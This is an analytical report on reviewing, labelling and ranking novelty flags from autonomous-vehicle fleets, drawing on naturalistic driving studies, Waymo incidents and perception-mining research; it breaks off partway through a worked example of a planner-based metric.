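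Whether a tow truck and a pickup count as an odd object or an odd arrangement depends partly on how the perception model draws its boxes. If it draws one box around both vehicles, the box contains a long, bent object unlike anything in normal traffic, and a per-object score could be high. If it draws two, the detector scores a tow truck and a pickup separately. Both are common, and only their arrangement is strange.

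The second collision came minutes after the first, so a flag for later review would not have prevented it. Such a flag might have helped if an earlier car had passed a similar tow safely and engineers had then tested the scene in simulation.

The flooded road of April 2026 is another possible counterexample, since standing water deep enough to stop a car is rare on most roads. A novelty flag would have picked out the right scene, but the failure described in the report published by NHTSA was in the response.

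Recalls cannot show which kind of scene is riskier per encounter, because Waymo's cars produce no filing when they safely pass a strangely towed vehicle or avoid a closed lane. The pickup caused two collisions in one day, perhaps out of very few encounters, while the eleven autumn incidents came from an unknown and probably much larger number of closures. Odd vehicles could be far more dangerous per encounter and still account for few of a fleet's failures.

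## What share of fleet flags prove benign?

No fleet operator or independent study appears to have reported what reviewers found when they checked a set of novelty flags, so there is no typical benign share to quote. The nearest measurements concern other kinds of flag, and each needs careful interpretation before it can be applied to novelty flags.

### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose first that "benign" means the perception model made no error. The benign share is then 1 minus the precision of the flags. The precision formula is easier to use when written as odds, with π for the base rate of errors, r for recall and q for the false-flag rate among error-free scenes:

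flags with errors / benign flags = (r / q) × π / (1 − π)

A flag multiplies the odds of an error by r/q. The base rate of errors depends on the perception model and on where the fleet drives, so two fleets with equally good detectors can have very different shares of benign flags.

The first row of the table is the earlier example of a million scenes. The other rows are just as hypothetical.

| Case | π | r | q | Flags per million scenes | Benign share |
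|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 30% | 1% | 10,290 | 97.1% |
| Base rate falls tenfold | 0.01% | 30% | 1% | 10,029 | 99.7% |
| Tighter threshold | 0.1% | 15% | 0.1% | 1,149 | 86.9% |
| Both | 0.01% | 15% | 0.1% | 1,015 | 98.5% |

When the base rate falls tenfold, reviewers get almost as many flags as before, but only 30 contain errors instead of 300. The base rate falls when the perception model improves, so a rising benign share can be a sign of progress. It also falls when a team counts hazards instead of errors, because fewer scenes contain a hazard, though recall will change too.

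Tightening the threshold removes nearly nine flags in ten and lowers the benign share to 87%, but the detector then misses 85% of the errors instead of 70%. The benign share falls only because r/q rises from 30 to 150. A threshold that halved both r and q would halve the reviewers' work without changing the benign share.

### Scenes that reviewers kept

Among operators, Waymo has come closest to publishing review outcomes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare situations to include in a public dataset. Rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of what they were given.

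Waymo's 70% figure does not measure how many flags were benign, because the reviewers discarded scenes for not being rare enough, and the vehicle may have driven perfectly in many of the scenes they kept. The rules also detected particular events, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, and did not measure a scene's distance from a model's training data.

The flags behind *CODA*, the collection of unusual road scenes, were more like novelty flags. A program grouped lidar points into objects, then dropped those that belonged to the background or that an ordinary detector recognised as common road users. About 10% of a million scenes had objects left over. People checked these flagged scenes and kept 1,057, or roughly 1% of them. To qualify, an object had to be unfamiliar and block, or be about to block, a path the car might take.

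The 1% figure may be too low, because the team later added 8,711 scenes without stating their origin. If they all came from the same flagged pool, the share kept would be nearly 10%. Either way, reviewers kept at most one in ten flagged scenes. Nobody checked how a vehicle behaved in any of them, so a kept scene contains an obstacle but not necessarily one that led to a hazard.

*CODA* also shows that a stricter threshold can exclude many scenes that people would keep. The program discarded an object if too much of it overlapped with background such as road or buildings. Of the 1,057 scenes that people had kept, the program flagged 1,040 at the setting the team used and 308 at the strictest setting they tried.

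### Rare scenes on inspection

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, scored six-second stretches of driving from 100 hours of test drives in Europe. Their detector, a Deep Isolation Forest, transforms the data with randomly initialised neural networks, then splits it at random until each stretch is separated from the others. Stretches that need fewer splits get higher anomaly scores. The inputs were a few measurements, including changes in speed, heavy rain, lane keeping and time to collision with a vehicle ahead.

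The team had no labels, so they wrote rules for what should count as anomalous, such as a high collision risk or poor lane keeping in heavy rain. Of the 100 stretches of driving with the highest scores, 84 matched a rule and 16 did not. Of 100 stretches chosen at random, 12 matched a rule.

The 16 stretches that matched no rule can't be read as the benign share, because a stretch can be dangerous without matching a rule or harmless despite matching one. One rule, "severe rain on dry road", sounds more like a sensor fault than a hazard. The rules also use the same measurements as the detector, so some agreement is inevitable. They covered only about 2% of the dataset, so a random sample of 100 should have contained about two matches, but it contained 12, and the paper does not explain the difference.

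Le and colleagues inspected video frames only for the most anomalous stretches. They present three: fast driving on a slippery road with unsafe lane boundaries, a close approach to another vehicle while the camera image was blurred, and sudden braking after the vehicle in front changed lanes without signalling. They conclude that high scores correspond to "genuine hazards or rare scenarios", two categories that a safety team would want to tell apart. They do not report how many stretches turned out to be harmless.

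A study at Bosch does give counts. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues built a statistical model of how conditions such as occlusion and reflection affect a lidar detector's chance of missing an object. They flagged test scenes with too many outcomes that were unlikely under the model, and experts then looked for a triggering condition missing from the model.

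| What the test concerned | Scenes reviewed | No new condition found |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 62 | 29 (47%) |
| Occlusion | 121 | 56 (46%) |
| Reflection | 23 | 10 (43%) |

These figures look much better than the others, but they rest on a looser standard, because the experts only had to name a plausible condition. In the test of missed objects, they most often named dense traffic and vehicle dimensions. Eight occurrences were labelling errors. When the team added three of the proposed conditions to the model, they accepted traffic density, rejected vehicle activity (whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving) and found the evidence on road type inconclusive. Adee and colleagues also warn that a scene where the experts found nothing may still contain a new triggering condition.

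### Braking and swerving triggers

The largest body of reviewed flags comes from naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars to record their everyday driving. Software flags moments when a sensor reading passes a threshold, and trained analysts watch the video. *Recognizing safety-critical events from naturalistic driving data* explains that the video review is necessary because such triggers have low sensitivity and specificity.

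Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, reports the analysts' verdicts on flags from the 100-Car study. The analysts counted a flag as valid if the video showed a crash, a near-crash or a milder "critical incident".

| Trigger | Invalid | Valid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw rate (a sudden swerve and return) | 84,648 | 1,651 | 98.1% |
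| Time to collision, ahead | 25,536 | 5,371 | 82.6% |
| Longitudinal acceleration (mainly hard braking) | 7,937 | 3,675 | 68.4% |
| Lateral acceleration | 3,269 | 88 | 97.4% |
| Time to collision, behind | 866 | 440 | 66.3% |
| Six others | 10,016 | 293 | 97.2% |
| Total | 132,272 | 11,518 | 92.0% |

One car accounts for much of that total, with about 65,000 yaw-rate flags. Sudweeks thinks such excessive numbers probably reflect faulty hardware or data. If all of that car's flags were invalid, leaving it out lowers the invalid share from 98% to about 92% for yaw rate, and from 92% to about 85% overall. A dirty lens that makes every scene look novel could cause the same problem in a fleet.

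Sudweeks then tried to filter the yaw-rate flags automatically. After excluding cars with 800 or more such flags, and flags that overlapped with other triggers, he had 10,330 invalid flags and 620 valid ones. A classifier separated the two using the shape of each swerve over time. According to the report's summary, it kept 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes while cutting invalid flags by 42%. The detailed results give 94% and 83% instead, but the difference matters little because the data contained only five crashes.

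The cut would have left analysts with about 4,300 fewer videos to review, but the invalid share would have fallen only from 94% to 92%, with about 5,990 invalid flags and 515 valid ones remaining. The share changes little because benign flags outnumbered the rest by 17 to 1 before the cut, which removes only two-fifths of them.

Braking and swerving triggers, like Waymo's Critic, respond to what the vehicle did rather than to how unusual the scene was. Unless a sensor is faulty, a scene they flag is therefore already further along the path from unusual input to harm. For a scene flagged as novel to involve this kind of hazard, the vehicle must also misperceive something and drive differently as a result. If "benign" means "no hazard", novelty flags are probably benign more often than trigger flags.

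That inference could be wrong. The yaw-rate threshold was loose (a swing of 4 degrees per second, within three seconds, at 15 mph or more), and a strict enough novelty threshold might do better. The drivers were human, so the analysts had no perception model to check, and the study can't show how many flags are benign in the sense of "no perception error".

Triggers based on evasive braking can miss hazards that novelty scores might catch. National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes, almost all involving a vehicle ahead that was slowing or had stopped. A threshold for hard deceleration had found nearly all the near-crashes, but most of the crashes had come from site reports and an automatic crash detector. In 17% of the crashes, the driver did not react at all. A braking trigger will not fire if the driver never notices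 the danger, or if an automated vehicle never detects it.

### Measuring the share properly

A team that wants its own figure has to choose one of the three meanings of "benign" before the review starts, because the figure depends on that choice. In the tests reported in *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024), researchers hid one scene of a different kind in a pool of driving scenes, and their program marked an average of 14 scenes as novel, about 3% of the pool. Some of the extra scenes were unusual in other ways, such as a night scene among mostly daytime ones, and the researchers counted these as unexpected successes. A reviewer looking for hazards might have called the same night scene benign.

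Estimating the benign share of all flags requires a random sample of them. Reviewing only the highest-scoring flags, as Le and colleagues did, measures the benign share of those flags alone. It also helps to group flags by incident and sample incidents at random, because otherwise one faulty camera or long roadwork site can fill the sample.

Two reviewers should judge each flag separately, without knowing its novelty score. Their disagreements show where the definition of a hazard is vague, and their agreement gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one finds 16 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer has caught 12 of the first one's 16, or 75%. If that is the second reviewer's general success rate, the sample contains about 15 / 0.75 = 20 hazards, and the two have found 19 of them. This estimate of the total tends to be too low, because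 hazards that are hard to see tend to escape both reviewers.

Sudweeks suspects that analysts become less vigilant when real events are so rare, although nobody had measured the effect. A team can measure it by mixing known hazards into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch.

The last requirement is a random sample of *unflagged* scenes, without which the team cannot estimate what the detector misses. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by having people inspect all 423,798 of its road images for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. Annotators reviewed each image at least twice, and the researchers checked a random 10%. They chose manual inspection partly because automatic pre-selection can exclude the challenging cases, which can then be recovered only by going back to the discarded images.

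A fleet records too many scenes to review them all, so it has to sample. SHRP 2, a study of about 3,400 American drivers, offers a precedent. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, ran a dozen triggers over 5,512,900 trip recordings, and analysts confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. To compare ordinary driving with the crashes, the team also drew 20,000 stretches of driving at random, in proportion to how much each person drove. The same kind of sample can reveal events the triggers missed.

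The sample has to be large. In the million-scene example, 700 of the 989,710 unflagged scenes contain an error, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about two. If the team found two, it could say with 95% confidence only that the detector had missed between 80 and 2,400 errors, which puts its recall between 11% and 79%. A sample of 30,000 would take ten times the reviewer hours and include about 21 errors, which would narrow the recall range only to between 22% and 41%.

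### What a benign record proves

Suppose that reviewers check n randomly chosen flags and find no hazard. If the true hazard rate among flags is h, the chance of this result is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 flags, h is about 0.1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one flag in 1,000 involves a hazard. A fleet with 100,000 such flags a year could still have up to 100 hazards among them.

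The bound assumes reviewers recognise every hazard. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 0.125%. It also assumes the flags are independent. If the 3,000 flags come from 300 incidents with ten near-identical flags each, the team has in effect reviewed only 300 independent flags, and the bound is closer to 1%.

The result is also an average over all flags. If 30 of the 3,000 flags show people in costume, those 30 flags without a hazard are compatible with a hazard rate of up to 9.5% for costumes. The sample includes only flagged scenes, so it can't be used to estimate the hazard rate in unflagged ones, such as a scene with a half-hidden pedestrian and a low novelty score.

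### Muting a category

After reviewing enough flags for people in harmless costumes, a team will want to stop. There is a good case for stopping, since benign flags take up reviewers' time and perhaps their attention. Ignoring the car that reported 65,000 swerves was clearly sensible, provided that someone also repaired its sensor.

However, a trigger can be worth keeping even when most of its flags are invalid. In the 100-Car study, 98% of all yaw-rate flags were invalid, but yaw rate was the only trigger for 17% of the safety events, or about 1,560 of 9,123. Switching it off would have removed those events from the study.

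A benign record also applies only to the software version that produced it. Retraining can change which costumes the perception model gets right, and a new planner can respond badly to an object that the old one handled well. Waymo's August 2025 release did worse with school buses than earlier software, though the buses had not changed. A team that has permanently muted a category won't get the flags that might have alerted it to such a change.

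It is safer to let each mute expire when a new software version comes out. The team can then replay the category's old scenes through the new version and review a random sample of fresh flags. A small sample will usually catch a serious change. If the new version makes 5% of the category's flags hazardous, 60 random flags will include at least one hazard about 95% of the time. For a rise to 0.5%, the same chance of detection would take about 600 flags.

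## What does it cost to review and label flagged scenes?

Reviewing and labelling flagged scenes mainly takes people's time. A reviewer may need a couple of minutes to confirm that a scene is harmless, and a labeller needs longer to mark the objects precisely enough for training. Most review happens after the drive, when a delay does little harm, but sometimes a person has to respond while the car waits in traffic.

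### From the car to a verdict

Operators publish little about how they process flags, but a workable triage procedure has five steps:

1. The car uploads the sensor data from around the flagged moment. Recordings in Waymo's public dataset last 20 seconds and contain ten lidar scans a second, each with five camera images, according to Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *VLMine*. At that rate, one flag brings in 1,000 images and 10,290 flags bring in over ten million.
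2. A program removes duplicates. In the Waymo method for finding rare objects, a labeller marks an object through the whole recording, and the program then deletes every other detection that overlaps with it. When several cars flag the same roadworks, it makes sense to keep the recording with the worst driving instead of the earliest one.
3. Engineers replay the scene through the current software, because an update may already have removed the error. They can also correct the error by hand and check whether the planned path changes.
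4. A reviewer watches the scene and gives a verdict: whether the perception model made an error, whether it changed the driving, and whether that endangered anyone.
5. The team drops the scene, sends it for labelling or opens a safety investigation. It can also do both of the last two.

Some events should go straight to review. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the truck developer says its safety organisation must analyse any crash that happens while a remote assistant is in contact with the vehicle.

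### Reviewer hours

If each flag takes t hours to review, the time spent per error found is

hours per error = t / precision

In the example of a million scenes, reviewing 10,290 flags at two minutes each takes 343 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work for one person. With 300 errors among the flags, that is 1.1 hours per error, compared with 33 hours if scenes were reviewed at random. The table uses the same two minutes per flag for the four hypothetical cases used earlier for the benign share.

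| Case | Flags | Reviewer hours | Errors among flags | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,290 | 343 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Base rate falls tenfold | 10,029 | 334 | 30 | 11.1 |
| Tighter threshold | 1,149 | 38 | 150 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1,015 | 34 | 15 | 2.3 |

When the base rate falls tenfold, each error costs about ten times as much to find.

The tighter threshold takes less review time per error but finds only half as many errors. To find the other 150, the team must review the remaining 9,141 flags, which takes 305 hours, or about two hours per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the errors lead to. If one error in 100 endangers somebody, the team finds three hazards in the 343 hours of review at the starting threshold, or one per 114 hours.

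### When real errors are rare

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. They probably miss some, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show it.

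Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, studied this effect with dashcam footage. Licensed drivers watched clips a third of a second long and reported whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. Such hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and only 4% in another. For comparison, 2.9% of flags in the million-scene example contain an error. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked.

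In the version of the experiment where viewers learned after each clip whether they were right, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards. For the most dangerous quarter, rarity raised the miss rate by 12 points, which at least doubled it, so obvious danger only partly offset the effect of rarity.

These miss rates won't carry over directly to desk reviewers, who have two minutes and can replay the scene. The effect was also smaller when viewers got no feedback, and many reviewers never find out whether their verdicts were right. On the other hand, hazards among flags may be far rarer than 4%. Three hazards in 10,290 flags is 0.03%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1%.

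If reviewers miss one error in five, they find 240 errors in the 343 hours instead of 300, and the time per error rises from 1.1 to 1.4 hours. More seriously, the team records the other 60 scenes as benign and may later use those verdicts to justify muting a category.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the explanation affects what a team should do:

- Song and Wolfe think the effect lies mainly in the decision. When hazards are rare, viewers want a clip to look more dangerous before they call it a hazard. If so, a team could mix known hazards into the queue to make them less rare.
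- Searchers also look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. A checklist that makes reviewers inspect each road user might help with that.
- Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, after an experiment with 60 people. Shorter shifts would be the natural remedy.

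Telling people about the effect does not seem to help. In one of the dashcam experiments, briefing half of the viewers on it beforehand made no difference. Hazards appeared in 10% of clips in one session and 1% in the other, and viewers still set a much stricter standard at 1%. This gives some support to adding known hazards. To raise the share of errors among the 10,290 flags from 2.9% to 10%, a team would have to add about 810 known errors, which would take 27 extra hours. The added errors would have to look like ordinary flags, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

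Pressure to find more can also increase false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) gave people searching for cancers false feedback about cancers they had missed. The searchers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. In triage, each false alarm sends a benign flag to the labellers or the safety investigators, whose time costs more.

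### When the car is waiting

A backlog in live review can leave cars stopped in the road, while an offline backlog delays a repair. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistance agents, who give information or suggest a path but do not steer. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests on their own before an agent answers.

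On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the car may first send an agent a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

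Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it in the other cases. Waymo adds that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

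City officials described more serious effects. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles.) Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

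### How a queue grows

A simple example shows how quickly such a backlog can build up. Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per request can clear 1,200 an hour. If 2,000 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 800 an hour. For a reviewers, s requests cleared per reviewer per hour and λ arrivals per hour, the backlog after h hours is

B = (λ − as) · h

and a new request then waits B / (as) hours. With these numbers, a car that asks after one hour waits 40 minutes, and a car that asks after two hours waits 80 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 1,000 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 200 an hour, so the 1,600 waiting requests take eight hours to clear.

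A live queue cannot grow like this forever, because a car waiting at one junction isn't sending requests from the next. But the waiting cars block other cars, which may then need help too. They may also block the ambulance, and if agents answer requests in order of arrival, the car in its way waits 40 minutes like any other. If 100 of the 2,000 hourly requests are urgent and agents take those first, they can answer them almost at once, and everyone else waits only slightly longer.

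A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's trouble lay in the timing and handling of requests at least as much as in the number of agents. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and each request had taken 30 seconds, the total would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. The calculation is rough because the figure of 70 dates from two months later, those agents also serve other cities, and stuck cars may have sent repeated requests.

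That fits the outside criticism. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that Waymo might lack a good system for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed its capacity, which can make delays compound. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The engineer Missy Cummings called for regulation of remote assistance in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

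Outsiders have little data to settle the question. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo was keeping the number of stops confidential. Waymo released it three weeks later. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistants intervene, and none disclosed it.

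Waymo addressed the problem mostly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to agents. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact an agent at dark signals, a Waymo product director told city supervisors, as reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This resembles removing duplicates in offline triage, because thousands of requests had one cause and a person can now answer them all at once.

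Most of the requests were probably benign flags, because the car already had a correct rule for dark signals and agents would nearly always have told it to go. If so, waiting for the review did more harm than the dark signals did. But a blanket instruction to go removes a check at the few junctions where going would be wrong, such as those where an officer is directing traffic.

Stalls have recurred in other conditions. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo cars caused backups on flooded streets in November, and that the company then suspended its San Francisco service ahead of further storms. These events don't test that fix, because neither was a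 citywide blackout.

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

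The car was right to hesitate in this case, and the human agent overrode it. An error rate can't be estimated from one incident, and the report does not explain the agent's answer. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures agents on both correctness and handling time. Those two goals conflict in a long queue, because every extra second of checking keeps other cars waiting.

### Which scenes to label

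After the verdict, the team has to decide which scenes to label. A labeller places a three-dimensional box around an object and follows it through the recording, which produces a labelled *track*. Tests on Waymo data by Jiang and colleagues in 2022 did not support labelling the perception model's errors first.

They treated a random 10% of the training recordings as labelled and hid the labels of the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, for labelling. One method estimated how common each object was. A detector trained on the labelled 10% drew boxes around objects, and a program took the detector's features inside each box and compressed them to ten numbers, x. A *normalising flow*, a type of density model, then learned a reversible function f that turns these numbers into a simple bell-shaped distribution. The rareness score is

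r = −log p(x) = −log p(f(x)) − log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Flow models tend to do badly on raw pixels, where they respond to local texture, but they work much better when trained on a detector's features.

Another method used the disagreement between five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. If sⱼ is the score that detector j gives an object, or zero if it misses the object, and s̄ is the average, the disagreement is

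v = ⅕ Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)²

The researchers also tried keeping v only for objects that passed the filter described earlier (more than 200 lidar points, less than 50 metres away). Finally, they applied the same filter to the density score. To check the results, they counted vehicles over 7 metres long, which are rare in the data, and retrained the detector. The last column shows average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect.

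| How the tracks were chosen | Large vehicles among them | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.873 |
| Five-detector disagreement | 13.7% | 0.869 |
| Disagreement with filter | 24.6% | 0.886 |
| Density | 30.6% | 0.882 |
| Density with filter | 31.9% | 0.904 (with a better automatic labeller) |
| Known errors and doubtful detections | not given | 0.865 |

If each track takes ten minutes to label, an invented figure, 1,268 tracks take 211 hours. Choosing tracks at random would yield about 33 large vehicles, or one per 6.4 hours of work. The combined method would yield 404, or about one every half hour. The actual work would take somewhat longer, because labellers must also check that each box contains an object, and the 1,268 tracks exclude false detections.

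For the test in the last row, the researchers used the hidden labels to pick tracks that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about. No real fleet could pick such tracks so well, yet the retrained detector did slightly worse than one retrained on random tracks. Picking by error favoured objects that were hard rather than rare, as the disagreement score did without the filter.

The methods differ little in precision, so their exact order matters less than the fact that error-driven picking did not help. The 0.904 is not comparable with the rows above it, because the team also used a stronger program to label the remaining 97% of tracks. With density alone, that program raised precision from 0.882 to 0.906, so the filter did not improve overall accuracy there.

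Most of the benefit for rare objects also doesn't show up in overall averages. The full method improved precision on large vehicles by 31% over a standard approach that relied on automatic labels. When the researchers doubled the budget to 6% of the tracks, the detector matched one trained on all the human labels, for both regular and large vehicles.

The density score also predicted where the detectors would fail. The researchers sorted labelled vehicles by rareness into groups of 2% and measured recall, the share of vehicles the detector found, in each group. Recall fell as rareness rose for every detector tested, including the one trained on all the labels. This link between novelty and error is stronger than in most of the driving results, perhaps because the score compared vehicles only with other vehicles.

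Some of the rarest "objects" were labelling mistakes. Others were boxes around parts of vehicles, such as a loading ramp, and one was a motorcycle under a trailer. Correcting a wrongly drawn box removes an error from the training data and costs less than labelling a new scene, but a reviewer might mark the box as benign because nothing was wrong on the road.

A supplementary test on pedestrians was less encouraging. With 10% of the remaining tracks labelled, average precision on the rarest 5% of pedestrians was 0.060 when the tracks were chosen by the selection method and 0.038 when they were chosen at random. Even a detector trained on all the labels reached only 0.111. Some of these pedestrians may be hard to detect for reasons other than rarity, and more labels will do little to improve detection of those.

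### After 2022

This experiment is now dated. Its detector processed one lidar scan at a time, and length is a crude stand-in for rarity, since a person in a dinosaur costume is rare but shorter than 7 metres. Later methods use general models already trained on images and text.

Researchers at Cruise developed VLMine, which used a vision-language model to describe any uncommon vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images. A language model then reduced each description to keywords such as "construction truck". VLMine scored each scene by its least common keyword, because an average would mostly reflect the ordinary cars around an unusual one.

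Ye and colleagues again labelled 3% of the Waymo data and compared VLMine with a method they call D-REM. For vehicles at least 10 metres long, average precision was 25.2% with VLMine and 16.7% with D-REM. In 2022, D-REM was the name for density-based mining, but Ye and colleagues describe theirs as an ensemble of five detectors, which in 2022 was a different method and found fewer large vehicles. The result therefore does not show that mining by keywords works better than mining by density.

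The ensemble favoured large vehicles and common objects that were hard to detect, while VLMine also picked out uncommon vehicles of normal size, such as a small dump truck. Ye and colleagues combined the two scores by choosing a scene only if no other scene scored at least as high on both and higher on one. For pedestrians up to 1.4 metres tall, many of them presumably children, average precision was 15.2% with the ensemble, 18.7% with VLMine and 21.6% with both. Precision for pedestrians of all heights fell slightly, from 66.4% to 65.4%.

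VLMine's descriptions were sometimes wrong. It mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck, and in another scene it mentioned a badly parked van but left out a fire engine. A wrong keyword may still be rare, so the program can pick a useful scene because of a wrong description. Its vision-language model was small and is now old, and current models should make fewer such mistakes.

### Benign flags worth labelling

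The value of a label depends on what the model can still learn from it, so a benign flag can be worth labelling and a real error may not be. The verdict describes only what happened on one drive. The table entries are judgements based on the experiments above.

| Flagged scene | Perception error? | Label it? | Investigate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in costume, tracked correctly but with low confidence | No | Yes, if the training data has few like it | No |
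| Pedestrian behind a van, missed with six lidar points | Yes | Little benefit | Yes: should the car have slowed down? |
| Overturned truck, reported as open road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another flag from a car with a dirty lens | Perhaps | No | Clean the lens and check how the car handles dirt |

The missed pedestrian is the case that a team can most easily lose. The 2022 filter would rightly remove that scene from the labelling queue. If labelling is the only destination for flags that aren't dropped, the scene disappears, although it may be the most dangerous of the four. It needs a separate route to the people who decide how fast a car should pass a parked van. (The next problem is whether software can find such scenes without a person watching each one.)

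A team should still label some errors. Some involve a familiar object in plain view, close to the car and covered in lidar points. Such an object is not hard to perceive, so the existing labels may be wrong, as with the hypothetical people crouching beside parked cars. In that case, relabelling the old examples may help more than adding new ones.

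## Can flags be ranked by danger instead of unfamiliarity?

Software can estimate how dangerous a flagged scene is, though not yet reliably. One method corrects the suspected perception error, reruns the planner and measures how much the planned driving changes. Another shows the scene to a vision-language model and asks whether anything in it could cause harm. Either method could shorten a review queue considerably. But a team that relied on them alone would discard many early signs of weaknesses that have not yet endangered anyone.

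### From the model to the whole vehicle

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should ask how unfamiliar data affects the whole robot, not only the accuracy of one model. Whether a model is competent on an input depends partly on what the robot does with the model's output. For example, they suggest that a developer could judge a delivery drone's vision model by how well the drone lands.

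The same applies to a car. If its perception model places a parked van one metre too far to the right, the error hardly matters when the car is two lanes away, but it may cause a scrape when the car is squeezing past. The van's image would get much the same novelty score in both cases. Sinha and colleagues add that it is often unclear how methods tested on image collections with new classes will affect a robot in use.

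### Rerunning the planner

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this idea into a score for object detectors. Their planner is a neural network that learned from recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They run it once on the true objects, o*, and once on the objects that the detector reported, o. The planner KL divergence (PKL) is the difference between the two predictions, summed over future moments:

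PKL = Σ_Δ D( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | o) )

Here x_{t+Δ} is the car's position Δ seconds from now, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log(P / Q)

If the detector makes no errors, the two predictions are identical and PKL is zero.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped car, with another car following behind. To keep the example small, the planner predicts only one future moment and three possible positions. (The probabilities are invented.)

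| Objects given to the planner | Well short of the stopped car | Just short of it | Level with it or past it | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
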